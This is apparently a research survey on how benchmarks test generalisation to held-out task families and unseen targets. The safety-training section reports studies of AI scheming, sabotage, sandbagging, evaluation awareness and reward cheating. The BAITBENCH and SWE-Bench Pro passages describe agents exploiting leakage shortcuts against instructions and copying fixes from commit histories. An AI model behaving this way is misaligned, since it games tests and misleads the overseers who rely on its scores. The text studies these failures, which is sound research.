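Models from 2025 lose less accuracy than earlier ones. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model settings, most of them using models released in 2025, and found that scores were on average 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort lost 1.3, and o3 lost 2.2. GPT-5.1 lost the most, 5.2 points at medium effort, but only 2.2 at minimal effort.

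The most widely quoted result in the original paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues comes from a different change, adding a detail meant to be irrelevant, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 repeat of this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original altered questions were never public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original test. However, GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the details as irrelevant. On those questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points and not statistically significant, even for GPT-4o. A second reviewing model classified 36% of the details as irrelevant, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and again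 there was no significant drop. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from models reasonably treating a detail as relevant because it was mentioned. With 117 questions, though, a small real effect would be hard to detect.

### New stories and harder numbers

GSM-SEM changes the story in a maths question but keeps the calculation. For example, language models rewrite a question about a spreading plague as one about a spreading rumour, with the same numbers and the same answer. A program checks the numbers, and two people review each question. Across the same 14 model settings, scores fell by an average of 4.0 points on rewritten GSM8K questions, compared with 1.2 points on plain paraphrases. On rewritten GSM-Symbolic questions, scores were 8.3 points lower than on the original GSM8K.

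Some of this drop comes from how Singh and colleagues selected the questions. They tested every rewritten question on three other models. If all three solved it, they kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. At the strictest setting, they discarded every question that all three had solved, and the average score fell by about 28% relative to GSM8K. Such a filter can lower scores by itself. Suppose models fail 1% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, for an overall error rate of about 5%. Keeping only the questions that at least one of three models failed raises a fourth model's error rate to about 30%, although no question has changed. The original questions did not go through this filter, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the new stories.

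The calculation doesn't always stay the same either. In one pair of variants, a shopper with $1,100 spends "all but $11" in the first and has 1% of her money left in the second, which adds a step. Another drawback of keeping the answer is that a model can get the variant right by remembering the original answer. While checking questions, Singh and colleagues found that models still gave the original answer to some faulty variants whose numbers had changed.

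Logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS) keeps the template, with its ranges and conditions, and searches for the fillings that are hardest for a given model. Mondorf and colleagues first record the model's internal activity during 200 correct answers to a template. They then score other fillings by how far the model's activity departs from that pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B, a filling that led to a wrong answer scored higher than one that led to a right answer about 80% of the time. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 highest-scoring fillings and repeats for 15 rounds.

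| Model | Drop from GSM8K, random fillings | Drop from GSM8K, LPDS fillings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.7 | 17.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the most robust of the seven models, all from 2024, dropping 2.3 points on the LPDS fillings. For at least half of the templates, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B failed every filling that the search had kept after six rounds.

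These scores do not predict how often a user will see an error, because users don't deliberately choose the numbers a model is most likely to get wrong. They test the stronger claim that a model can solve a template with any numbers. A random sample of 50 fillings could easily miss the few that a model gets wrong among 2,096. A failure still needs interpretation, since Mondorf and colleagues found that fillings of middling difficulty mostly led to small arithmetic errors, while the hardest often led to serious reasoning errors.

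### What a small drop leaves open

Both designs test whether a system has memorised particular questions or is sensitive to their wording and numbers, but not whether it can handle a new task family. A program that stored the 100 formulas behind GSM-Symbolic and matched each question to its formula would score 100% on all 50 sets, yet have no method for any other question. It would fail on any GSM1k problems that needed other formulas, but a system that had practised every kind of school problem in GSM8K could still do well. Benchmarks that their makers refresh by date with familiar kinds of questions don't test new task families either.

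Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on murder mysteries, and it did about as well on untouched stories as on the ones it had trained on. Rebuilding the test with fresh stories of the same kind would therefore probably have shown almost no drop, even though the model had gained a lot from practice on that family.

Training on some templates can also improve accuracy on new templates of the same kind. Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on difficult instances of some GSM-Symbolic templates, and its accuracy on held-out templates rose from 69.3% to 83.0%. A small drop in accuracy on rewritten questions is therefore evidence against heavy reliance on memorised questions, but not evidence of how well the system handles task families it was not trained on.

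## Leaving out whole task families

To find out how a system handles unfamiliar kinds of task, researchers sort tasks into families, train the system on some of them and test it on the rest. The transfer gain is how much this training raises the system's score on the test families. The holdout gap is how much higher the score would be if the system had also trained on the test families. If training on other families takes a system from 0% to 35% on a new family, and training on that family as well would have taken it to 90%, the transfer gain is 35 points and the holdout gap is 55. Studies more often report the transfer gain, which needs only one training run.

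### Instruction tuning

Two projects in 2021 used this design to study instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a language model on many existing datasets rewritten as plain-English instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test a cluster, they trained a separate copy of the model without that cluster's datasets.

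They also removed tasks closely related to the test cluster. When they tested inference, for example, they left out paraphrase detection, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model without instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. This is weak evidence of transfer between families, because the two models also had different pretraining. The count also uses the instruction wording that scored best on the held-out task's development data, where such data existed. Comparing FLAN with its own starting model comes closer to measuring the gain from transfer. FLAN did better on most datasets, but on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph.

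Wei and colleagues also held out three clusters and trained on between one and seven others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose as they added training clusters, with no sign of levelling off, although sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. In another experiment, they varied the size of the model. Models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved on the held-out clusters, while models with 8 billion or fewer got worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

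The second project, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), produced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. Its developers also had 62 datasets and 12 types of task, but they trained one main model and held out four types at once: inference, sentence completion, word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of a word applies) and coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to). T0 outperformed its starting model on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of them, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. The team reported each dataset's median score across all prompts, because choosing the best prompt on validation data would have leaked information about the held-out tasks.

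Even a 3-billion-parameter version of T0 gained from the training, unlike FLAN's smaller models. The T0 team thinks the reason may be a different pretraining method or more varied prompts. How much training helps on a new task family therefore depends on the model and how it was trained, as well as on how similar the new family is to the ones used in training.

### What the held-out clusters still shared

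A held-out cluster can share its answer format with the training clusters. FLAN's prompts list the permitted answers at the end of every classification task, so a model that was never trained on inference tasks has still been trained to choose from such a list. Wei and colleagues tested the untuned model with GPT-3's prompts instead, and their comparison cannot separate better inference from familiarity with the format. The effect of format can be large. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the prompts no longer listed the answer options.

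Another experiment by Wei and colleagues supports the same suspicion. They fine-tuned the model on the same datasets without instructions, using either bare inputs and outputs or inputs preceded only by the dataset's name. Both versions did much worse than FLAN on held-out clusters. Much of what carried over was apparently the ability to follow a written instruction. That ability is useful and does generalize, but it is little evidence that practising translation helps a model reason about what follows from a sentence.

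Scores on held-out task families can depend heavily on how the task is presented. T0's median score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them.

Different clusters can also require the same skill. The T0 team calls the division of language tasks "fuzzy" and says it grouped datasets by format rather than by the skill they require. It held out sentence completion partly because the task might be too similar to inference. FLAN's commonsense cluster contains several sentence completion datasets, including HellaSwag, and Wei and colleagues kept that cluster in training when they tested inference. If the T0 team's worry is justified, FLAN was trained on tasks similar to those it was tested on.

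Pretraining can also expose a model to tasks related to the held-out ones. The T0 team checked that data from its held-out tasks had not leaked into the pretraining text, but notes that the text probably still contains explicit examples of common tasks, such as web pages that list trivia questions with their answers. A search for known datasets would not find every such page. In both projects, the held-out families were new to the instruction tuning, but the models may have seen similar tasks in pretraining.

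### Household chores and school science

The same difficulty affects current work on agents. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, which sets experiments from elementary-school science, both have official held-out tests. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests contain new tasks of types that also occur in training. ALFWorld's training set includes all six of its task types, and its official test is called "unseen" because the rooms are new. Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, on recordings of a scripted expert. It solved 94.1% of the official ALFWorld test, more than the 89.6% they list for a rule-based expert, so the test has little room to show further improvement.

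They therefore made their own split by task type. In ALFWorld, the training types were putting an object somewhere, cleaning an object before putting it away, and examining an object under a lamp. The held-out types were heating an object before putting it away, cooling it first, and putting away two objects. In ScienceWorld, they trained on 17 tasks, such as boiling and measuring melting points, and held out 13, such as growing plants and testing conductivity. They call the two sides of the split "easy" and "hard".

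The table gives success rates for four models after two kinds of fine-tuning. "Plain" means ordinary fine-tuning with no help at test time. "With examples" means the prompt contained two recordings of similar tasks during both training and testing.

| Model | Fine-tuning | ALFWorld: trained types | ALFWorld: new types | ScienceWorld: trained tasks | ScienceWorld: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
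| Ministral 3-8B | Plain | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| | With examples | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | Plain | 61.6 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| | With examples | 86.3 | 73.8 | 31.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Plain | 86.3 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| | With examples | 84.9 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | Plain | 98.6 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 14.1 |
| | With examples | 97.3 | 91.8 | 50.6 | 29.7 |

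After plain fine-tuning, every model scored 60 to 76 points lower on the new ALFWorld types than on the trained ones. The new types may simply be harder, so these differences are not holdout gaps. For Qwen 2.5-7B, however, the official test allows a rough estimate of the gap. Of its 134 tasks, 73 are of the trained types and 61 are of the others. The model trained on all six types failed about eight tasks. Even if all eight were among the 61, it solved about 87% of them, compared with 21.3% for the model trained on three types, so the holdout gap is at least 65 points. Having half as much training data may explain some of the gap, but probably not much, because the model trained on three types still solved 86.3% of the tasks of those types.

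Ministral still improved on the new task types. Before any training, it solved none of the new ALFWorld tasks and 8% of the others. After fine-tuning on the three training types, it solved 34.4% of tasks from the new types and 98.6% from the trained ones. Part of the gain on new types is probably knowledge of the simulation itself, such as which commands it accepts. Gemma, which also started at zero on the new types, gained almost nothing on them.

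These types may not be separate task families. To put away a clean mug, the agent finds it, carries it to the sink, cleans it and carries it to the shelf. To put away a hot mug, it follows the same steps but heats the mug in a microwave instead of cleaning it in the sink. If a family is a set of templates that one method solves, heating and cleaning belong to the same family, and the result is closer to a template gap. That reading is worse for the models, because they would have failed on tasks that a method they had already practised could solve.

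The scores with examples need a different interpretation because the recordings supplied for a new type of task came from that same type. A model asked to heat a potato could read how an expert had heated something else. The type was new to the model's weights, but the system's store of recordings already included examples of it. When Ferraz and colleagues gave an untuned Ministral two recordings from the training types only, it solved 11.5% of the held-out ALFWorld tasks, compared with 47.0% when the recordings came from the held-out types. Learning from two examples is a valuable ability, but the 88.5% in the table doesn't show how the agent would do on a chore that nobody had recorded.

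In tests with poorer recordings, Ministral fine-tuned with examples still did better on ALFWorld than the same model with plain fine-tuning, even when all the recordings came from the task types used in training. It lost this advantage when it had no recordings. It had apparently learned during fine-tuning to adapt other solutions, a skill that can transfer between task types.

The held-out types also had some influence on development, because Ferraz and colleagues chose long training runs after noticing that success, particularly on held-out groups, kept rising after the usual signal indicated that training should stop.

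Many studies still report one held-out score per benchmark. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares ways for agents to store experience, and its own method reaches 97.3% on held-out ALFWorld tasks with Gemma-4-31B. That score supports a comparison between kinds of memory on the same tasks. But plain fine-tuning already reaches 94.1% within known task types, so a pooled score this high is no evidence about performance on new types.

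Ferraz and colleagues trained their agents to copy an expert. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, might generalise better to held-out families because the model practises recovering from its own mistakes, or worse because it finds tricks that work only on the families it trained on. Ferraz and colleagues' results don't show which is true.

### Safety training

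Safety training needs to produce good behaviour in situations its developers did not think to train on. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested this for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against deception and covert action. The training used a narrow set of environments in which the models had a reason to break rules secretly.

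The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Some covered other kinds of misconduct, including sabotage, cheating to earn a reward, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The evaluations also used new settings, from software engineering to strategy games. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

These are large transfer gains. They combine new families of misconduct with new environments, so we cannot tell from them which kind of novelty accounts for the remaining failures. In some of these failures, the models ignored the rules, and in very rare cases they invented new rules.

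All 26 evaluations were artificial, like the training environments, so a model that learned to behave well whenever a situation looked like a test would pass them all. After the training, o3 stated in 4.5% of samples that it was being evaluated, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. By altering o3's reasoning, Apollo Research found that thinking about being evaluated makes covert actions less likely.

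By a rough calculation, the samples that mentioned a test can explain only part of the improvement. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell by 12.6 percentage points, and these samples would account for at most 4.5 of those points, even if every one of them would otherwise have included a covert action. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. But a model may also recognise a test without saying so, which the calculation does not count. A held-out test of misconduct cannot rule this out if models can recognise it as a test.

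The same study also measured how reinforcement learning affects behaviour outside the trained tasks. In an experimental OpenAI run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, the share of samples in which the model stated that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, although nobody had set out to train this. Reinforcement learning can therefore change behaviour well beyond the trained task families, but the figure does not measure how well the model would solve unfamiliar tasks.

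In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a narrower held-out test. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks, while another benchmark for the same failure stayed hidden.

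The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline),

where 1 is a perfect score. A method that raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8 achieves half of it. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore got zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it a third. This rule favours methods that work on several benchmarks at once.

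For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

In this study, the hidden benchmark was a new test of a failure the agents were already working on. A method against sycophancy faced new questions about sycophancy, not a test of deception, so the templates were new but the task family was mostly the same. Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to examine further, which made it validation data for those methods. Their separate final test was Petri, an automated audit that draws a model into adversarial situations over several turns. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every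 failure and conversation length.

Training against one failure can also make another worse. So in a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 had worked on, so it held out no task family.

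Researchers could test transfer between families directly by training against nine of the ten failures, measuring the tenth, and repeating this until each had been left out once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and this test would give some idea of what to expect from them.

### Who decides what a family is

Every result of this kind depends on how tasks are grouped into families. Researchers usually group them by their conventional labels, which are convenient but inconsistent. COPA, a small dataset that asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, belongs to commonsense reasoning in FLAN and to sentence completion in T0. *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) classes the prompts it took from COPA as entailment, another name for inference, together with those from RTE, a standard inference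 dataset. Holding out inference therefore means removing COPA from training under that classification, but not under FLAN's.

Grouping by solution method gets closer to what matters for transfer, and it can bring together tasks that look unrelated. *SkillGLoW* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically for agents that write down what they have learned. For each task an agent has worked on, the system takes the instruction, the record of the agent's actions, the agent's notes and a short description of how the agent solved the task. The description has the largest weight in deciding which tasks belong together. The system clusters the tasks many times with different settings and bases the final families on how often each pair of tasks ends up in the same group.

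The resulting library, with one piece of advice per family, raised average success on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 73.9% to 83.9%. Since ALFWorld has only six types of task, the unseen tasks very probably shared a type with some of the 42 ALFWorld tasks that the agents had worked on. The result fits Yan and colleagues' claim that a procedure is reusable within its family.

Families defined by method have two weaknesses as a basis for held-out tests. First, they depend on which agent solved the tasks, because one may search through a list where another sorts it first. Second, tasks in different families can still share steps. Putting away two objects is a different procedure from putting away one, so the two tasks could be in different families, even though the longer task is the shorter one done twice. Ferraz and colleagues note that many of their held-out ALFWorld tasks combine steps from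 the training tasks in this way.

Grouping tasks by the embeddings of their descriptions needs no human judgement about methods, but it tends to separate related tasks that are worded differently. Many of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found share only an algorithm, so a split by embedding distance could easily put one problem in the training set and its duplicate in the test set. Clustering also imposes boundaries even where tasks differ only gradually, so a test task near a boundary may have its closest relative in the training set.

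A more direct approach is to measure transfer. Researchers train a model on one candidate family, test it on another, and treat the two as related if the score rises. With FLAN's 12 clusters, this would take 12 training runs and yield 132 results, one for each ordered pair. Pairwise tests would miss families that help only in combination, and checking every combination of 12 clusters would take more than 4,000 runs. Whether two families count as related would also depend on the model, since the training clusters that helped FLAN at 137 billion parameters hurt it at 8 billion.

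Defining task families by measured transfer is also circular. If researchers call two groups separate families only when training on one does not help with the other, a test on a held-out family is bound to show little transfer, and the result will reflect how they drew the boundary more than how well the model generalizes. Measured transfer is more useful as a check on families defined in some other way, since an unexpectedly large gain on a held-out family is a reason to look for a shared format or skill.

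Each method misses different related tasks, so a cautious tester can combine the methods and remove from training every task that any of them links to the test family. But merging all linked tasks into larger families would soon leave only one family, because inference resembles sentence completion, which resembles commonsense reasoning, which overlaps with reading comprehension. Wei and colleagues avoided this by removing, along with each test cluster, only the clusters directly linked to it. When they tested reading comprehension, they dropped a cluster that combined it with commonsense but kept the pure commonsense cluster.

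Removing neighbours reduces the training data and doesn't solve the problem of having few families. FLAN had 12 clusters, T0 held out four types of task, and the ALFWorld split holds out three. These are all fewer than the 19 groups that the method of Lee and colleagues needs for a finite 95% interval. A tester can report the result on each family, but has no statistical basis for giving a range that would cover the result on the next one.

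## Testing on targets never seen before

Targets are usually easier to tell apart than task families, because patients have record numbers and code repositories have names. Keeping some targets out of training matters because a system can often get a case right by recognising the target. For example, ten scans of one patient show the same ribs and the same disease. If nine of them are in the training data, a system can match the ribs in the tenth and repeat the diagnosis without using any signs of disease. Testing on new patients prevents this problem, called entity leakage, even if they come from the same hospital.

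### A hidden offset for each source

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted this kind of leak in artificial data. Each row has 50 numeric features and an identifier for its source, which stands for something like a user or a device. The number to predict is

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where x is the row's features, β is a set of weights common to all sources, and bₑ is an offset that belongs to source e and has no connection with the features. The features account for about 40% of the variance in y, the offset for another 40% and noise for the remaining 20%.

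Each source contributes four training rows and one public test row, all with nearly the same features. Prasad and colleagues arranged this deliberately, but even with a random 80–20 split of the same rows, 99.8% of test rows would share a source with at least one training row.

If the total variance of y is 1, a system that has learned β but ignores the identifiers has a mean squared error of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, from the offset and the noise. A system that only looks up the source and averages its four training values gets both the feature part and the offset nearly right, so its error is 0.2 + 0.2/4 = 0.25. On a new source it has no values to look up and can do no better than guess the overall average, with an error of 1. The leak therefore lets the lookup system score much better on the public test than the system that learned β, although the lookup is useless for new sources.

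A third system could learn β and also estimate the offset of each source it knows. Its error would be about 0.25 on known sources and 0.6 on new ones, a holdout gap of 0.35. This would be the best system for someone who expects both kinds of source, but a single score from the public test would not show its higher error on new sources.

Prasad and colleagues gave this dataset to seven AI agents, which had to repeatedly edit a program to lower its error on the public test. A hidden test contained only new sources. Two language models classified each final program by whether it exploited the shortcut, and on average they flagged 82.5% of the programs. The rate ranged from 55% for Kimi K2.5 to 98% or more for Claude Opus 4.6. Across all three datasets in the study, the rate was 57.1%. One of the other datasets had near-copies of test rows in its training data, and the other had random labels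 that no legitimate method could predict.

Whether all of this counts as cheating is debatable. The agents were told to improve the public score, the identifiers were in the data, and looking up a known source is legitimate if future rows will come from known sources. But in half of the runs, the instructions also explicitly ruled out gains that depended on entity overlap, and the rate across the three datasets was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% in the other runs. A developer who lets an agent improve a model should therefore keep a test with new targets hidden from the agent.

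### Splitting proteins by similarity

Two proteins with different names can be nearly identical and do the same job, because evolution makes new proteins by small changes to old ones. Biologists therefore often split data by sequence identity rather than by name. Sequence identity is the share of positions at which two aligned chains of amino acids match. For example, two chains of 20 amino acids that match at 12 positions have 60% identity.

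Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, tested this on the task of predicting how strongly each of 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids) acts against the bacterium *E. coli*. Their program, Refnd, links peptides that have more than 50% sequence identity and is designed to keep linked peptides on the same side of the split.

Chains of links make this difficult. If peptide A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong together, even if A and C have little in common. In a dense dataset, such chains can join almost everything into one indivisible group. Refnd therefore cuts large groups into smaller, tightly linked communities and assigns each community to one side. Some links still cross the split, so it deletes every training peptide linked to a test peptide. In this experiment, the final training, validation and test sets together averaged about 8,870 peptides, so roughly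 a fifth of the data was lost.

Lavertu and colleagues compared Refnd with a random split and MMseqs2, a common program that groups similar sequences by quick approximate rules. They cut the other two splits' training sets to the size of Refnd's. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured potency, averaged over ten splits of each kind.

| Split | Close relatives left in training | Linear model | Small neural network |
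|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Most test peptides have one, often nearly identical | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2, 50% identity | A substantial share of test peptides still have one above 50% | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd, 50% identity | Few test peptides have one above 50% | 0.516 | 0.505 |

Lavertu and colleagues give counts of training-set relatives for only one random split. In that split, 1,494 of the roughly 2,200 test peptides (about two-thirds) had a relative in the training set with at least 80% identity, and 231 (about one-tenth) had none above 50%.

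The split also affects which model looks better. The neural network led by 0.065 under the random split and by 0.022 under MMseqs2, but trailed slightly under Refnd. Its lead apparently came mostly from memorizing relatives of the test targets. A developer using the random split would have chosen the more complicated model for an advantage that may not exist on new families.

The three test sets contain different peptides, so some of the decline could come from harder cases. Results within the single random split point the same way as the table, however. The network's correlation was 0.729 on peptides with a relative above 80% and 0.498 on those with none above 50%. (The linear model scored 0.631 and 0.448, so the network kept some of its lead on the distant peptides. With only 231 of them, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, and that lead could be chance.)

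Even Refnd's test families may not be new to the whole system. Both models took their inputs from ESM-C, a protein language model pretrained on a large collection of sequences. That collection may have included relatives of the test peptides, though not their potency measurements.

The 50% threshold is a choice, and a stricter split isn't always better. A laboratory that makes small changes to known peptides will mostly work with peptides similar to those in the training data, so a random split may represent its work quite well. Lavertu and colleagues recommend measuring how far the sequences of interest are from the training data and setting the threshold so that the test peptides are about as far from it.

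### Drugs and proteins

Predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein involves two targets, so there are four cases. The drug and the protein may both appear in other training pairs, only the drug may be new, only the protein may be new, or both may be new.

A random split tests only the first case. The Davis dataset pairs each of 68 drugs with each of 442 proteins, so every drug and protein in the test set is practically certain to appear in other pairs in training. A system can then do well by learning that one drug binds to nearly every protein and another to hardly any, which works like the offset in the artificial data.

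*HierDTA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all four cases for its own system on Davis and KIBA, a larger dataset with 2,111 drugs and 228 proteins. The table gives the mean squared error and the concordance, which is the probability that the system correctly ranks two drug-protein pairs with different binding strengths. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. The two datasets measure binding in different units, so their errors are not comparable.

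| Case | Davis: error | Davis: concordance | KIBA: error | KIBA: concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 0.174 | 0.905 | 0.140 | 0.888 |
| New drug | 0.637 | 0.710 | 0.335 | 0.777 |
| New protein | 0.347 | 0.854 | 0.321 | 0.753 |
| Both new | 0.606 | 0.704 | 0.511 | 0.675 |

On Davis, performance drops far more when the drug is new than when the protein is new. Xu and colleagues suggest that the dataset's 68 drugs give the system too little variety to learn from. On KIBA, which has about 30 times as many drugs, the two cases are about equally hard. The size of a target gap therefore depends partly on the training data, and the Davis result doesn't show that new drugs are harder than new proteins in general.

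A single average over the cases would also hide changes in ranking. HierDTA had the lowest error of the nine systems compared on Davis when the drug and target were both known. With new drugs, its error was 0.637, higher than the 0.548 of an earlier system, DMFF-DTA. The errors varied by 0.095 and 0.063 between repeated runs, so this doesn't establish that DMFF-DTA is better with new drugs, but it does mean that HierDTA's lead on known pairs can't be assumed to hold for them.

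The four cases differ in their training sets as well as in what is new. Holding out a fifth of the drugs and a fifth of the proteins leaves 64% of a full table of pairs for training, while holding out only drugs or only proteins leaves 80%. *ColdDDI* (2026), which concerns interactions between two drugs, avoids this problem by training a system on pairs from one set of drugs and testing that same system on pairs with zero, one and two new drugs. The new drugs could still happen to be harder.

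Xu and colleagues hold out drugs and proteins by identifier, without checking for similarity. Most of the proteins are kinases, a large family of related enzymes, and the protein structures given to the system cover only the part that makes each one a kinase. The inputs also record whether an amino acid is mutated, so some proteins counted as different are probably variants of one another. The score for new proteins therefore measures how well the system handles another kinase. A claim about unrelated proteins would need a split like Refnd's or a test on a different protein family.

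### Unfamiliar code repositories

Language models have often been trained on the code they are asked to repair. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are based on real bug reports from popular open-source repositories, whose code and repairs are on the public web. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

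*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 tasks by repository. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Another 858 tasks from 12 similar repositories remain private for later checks. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases bought from startups. According to Scale AI's launch post, also titled *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%.

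The lower commercial scores are weak evidence of a target gap, although Scale AI takes them as a more realistic measure of generalization. The 4.9-point difference for Opus has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could be chance. GPT-5's 8.2-point difference is less likely to be chance, but both calculations treat the tasks as independent. This probably understates the uncertainty, because the tasks come from only 29 repositories and scores varied a great deal between them. The startups' code may also be harder to work on.

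The public repositories were also meant to be unfamiliar to the models. Deng and colleagues chose ones with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, because they expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. If companies did avoid it, both sets were new to the models and familiarity cannot explain the difference, but otherwise it may explain some of it. The 858 private tasks would make a better comparison with the public set because their repositories were chosen in the same way.

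The paper's tables list Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial one, but much of this 33.6-point difference probably comes from the environment rather than the change of target. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard gives the same 42.7% for runs with up to 250 steps and no limit on cost, while the commercial scores appear to date from the launch, when runs had tighter limits and the best public scores were about 23%.

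The tasks themselves have faults too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks among the 731, and experienced engineers found 249. Some tests reject correct repairs because they require details missing from the task description, while others accept incomplete repairs. By then the best public score had reached 80.3%, so the top-scoring model must have passed some broken tasks. Nobody has published a similar audit of the commercial set. If its share of faulty tasks is different, the comparison between the two sets could be skewed in either direction.

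Holding out repositories also doesn't stop a model from finding the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, instead kept the tasks the same and disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified so that a model would not recognise them. A translation layer renamed files, classes and functions, so Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did.

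| Model | Original repositories, % solved | Disguised repositories, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7 | 42.3 |

Gemini's score may have fallen the most because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. For the other three models, new names alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered it by 0 to 2 points. The models also took longer to navigate the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same repair.

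One objection is that the new names are less descriptive. Any programmer can guess from the name `QuerySet`, but not from `LedgerSuite`, that the class has to do with database queries, so the disguise might slow down even someone who had never heard of Django. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But a loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

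The disguise also affects two kinds of memory at once. A model may remember a particular bug and its repair, which is contamination at the instance level, or it may know Django in general, which is familiarity with the target. Testing on new bugs in old repositories would separate them, since only the second kind of memory would help. If a company wants an agent to work on private code that doesn't use Django, neither kind helps, so both make the public score too optimistic.

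### Audit tools and unfamiliar models

For a tool that detects lies or misconduct by AI systems, the target is the model it examines. Developers can build such a tool only on models whose behaviour they already know, but they need it for models whose behaviour they don't. A proper test therefore holds out whole models, together with every version fine-tuned from the same base model, because those versions are related, as two kinases are.

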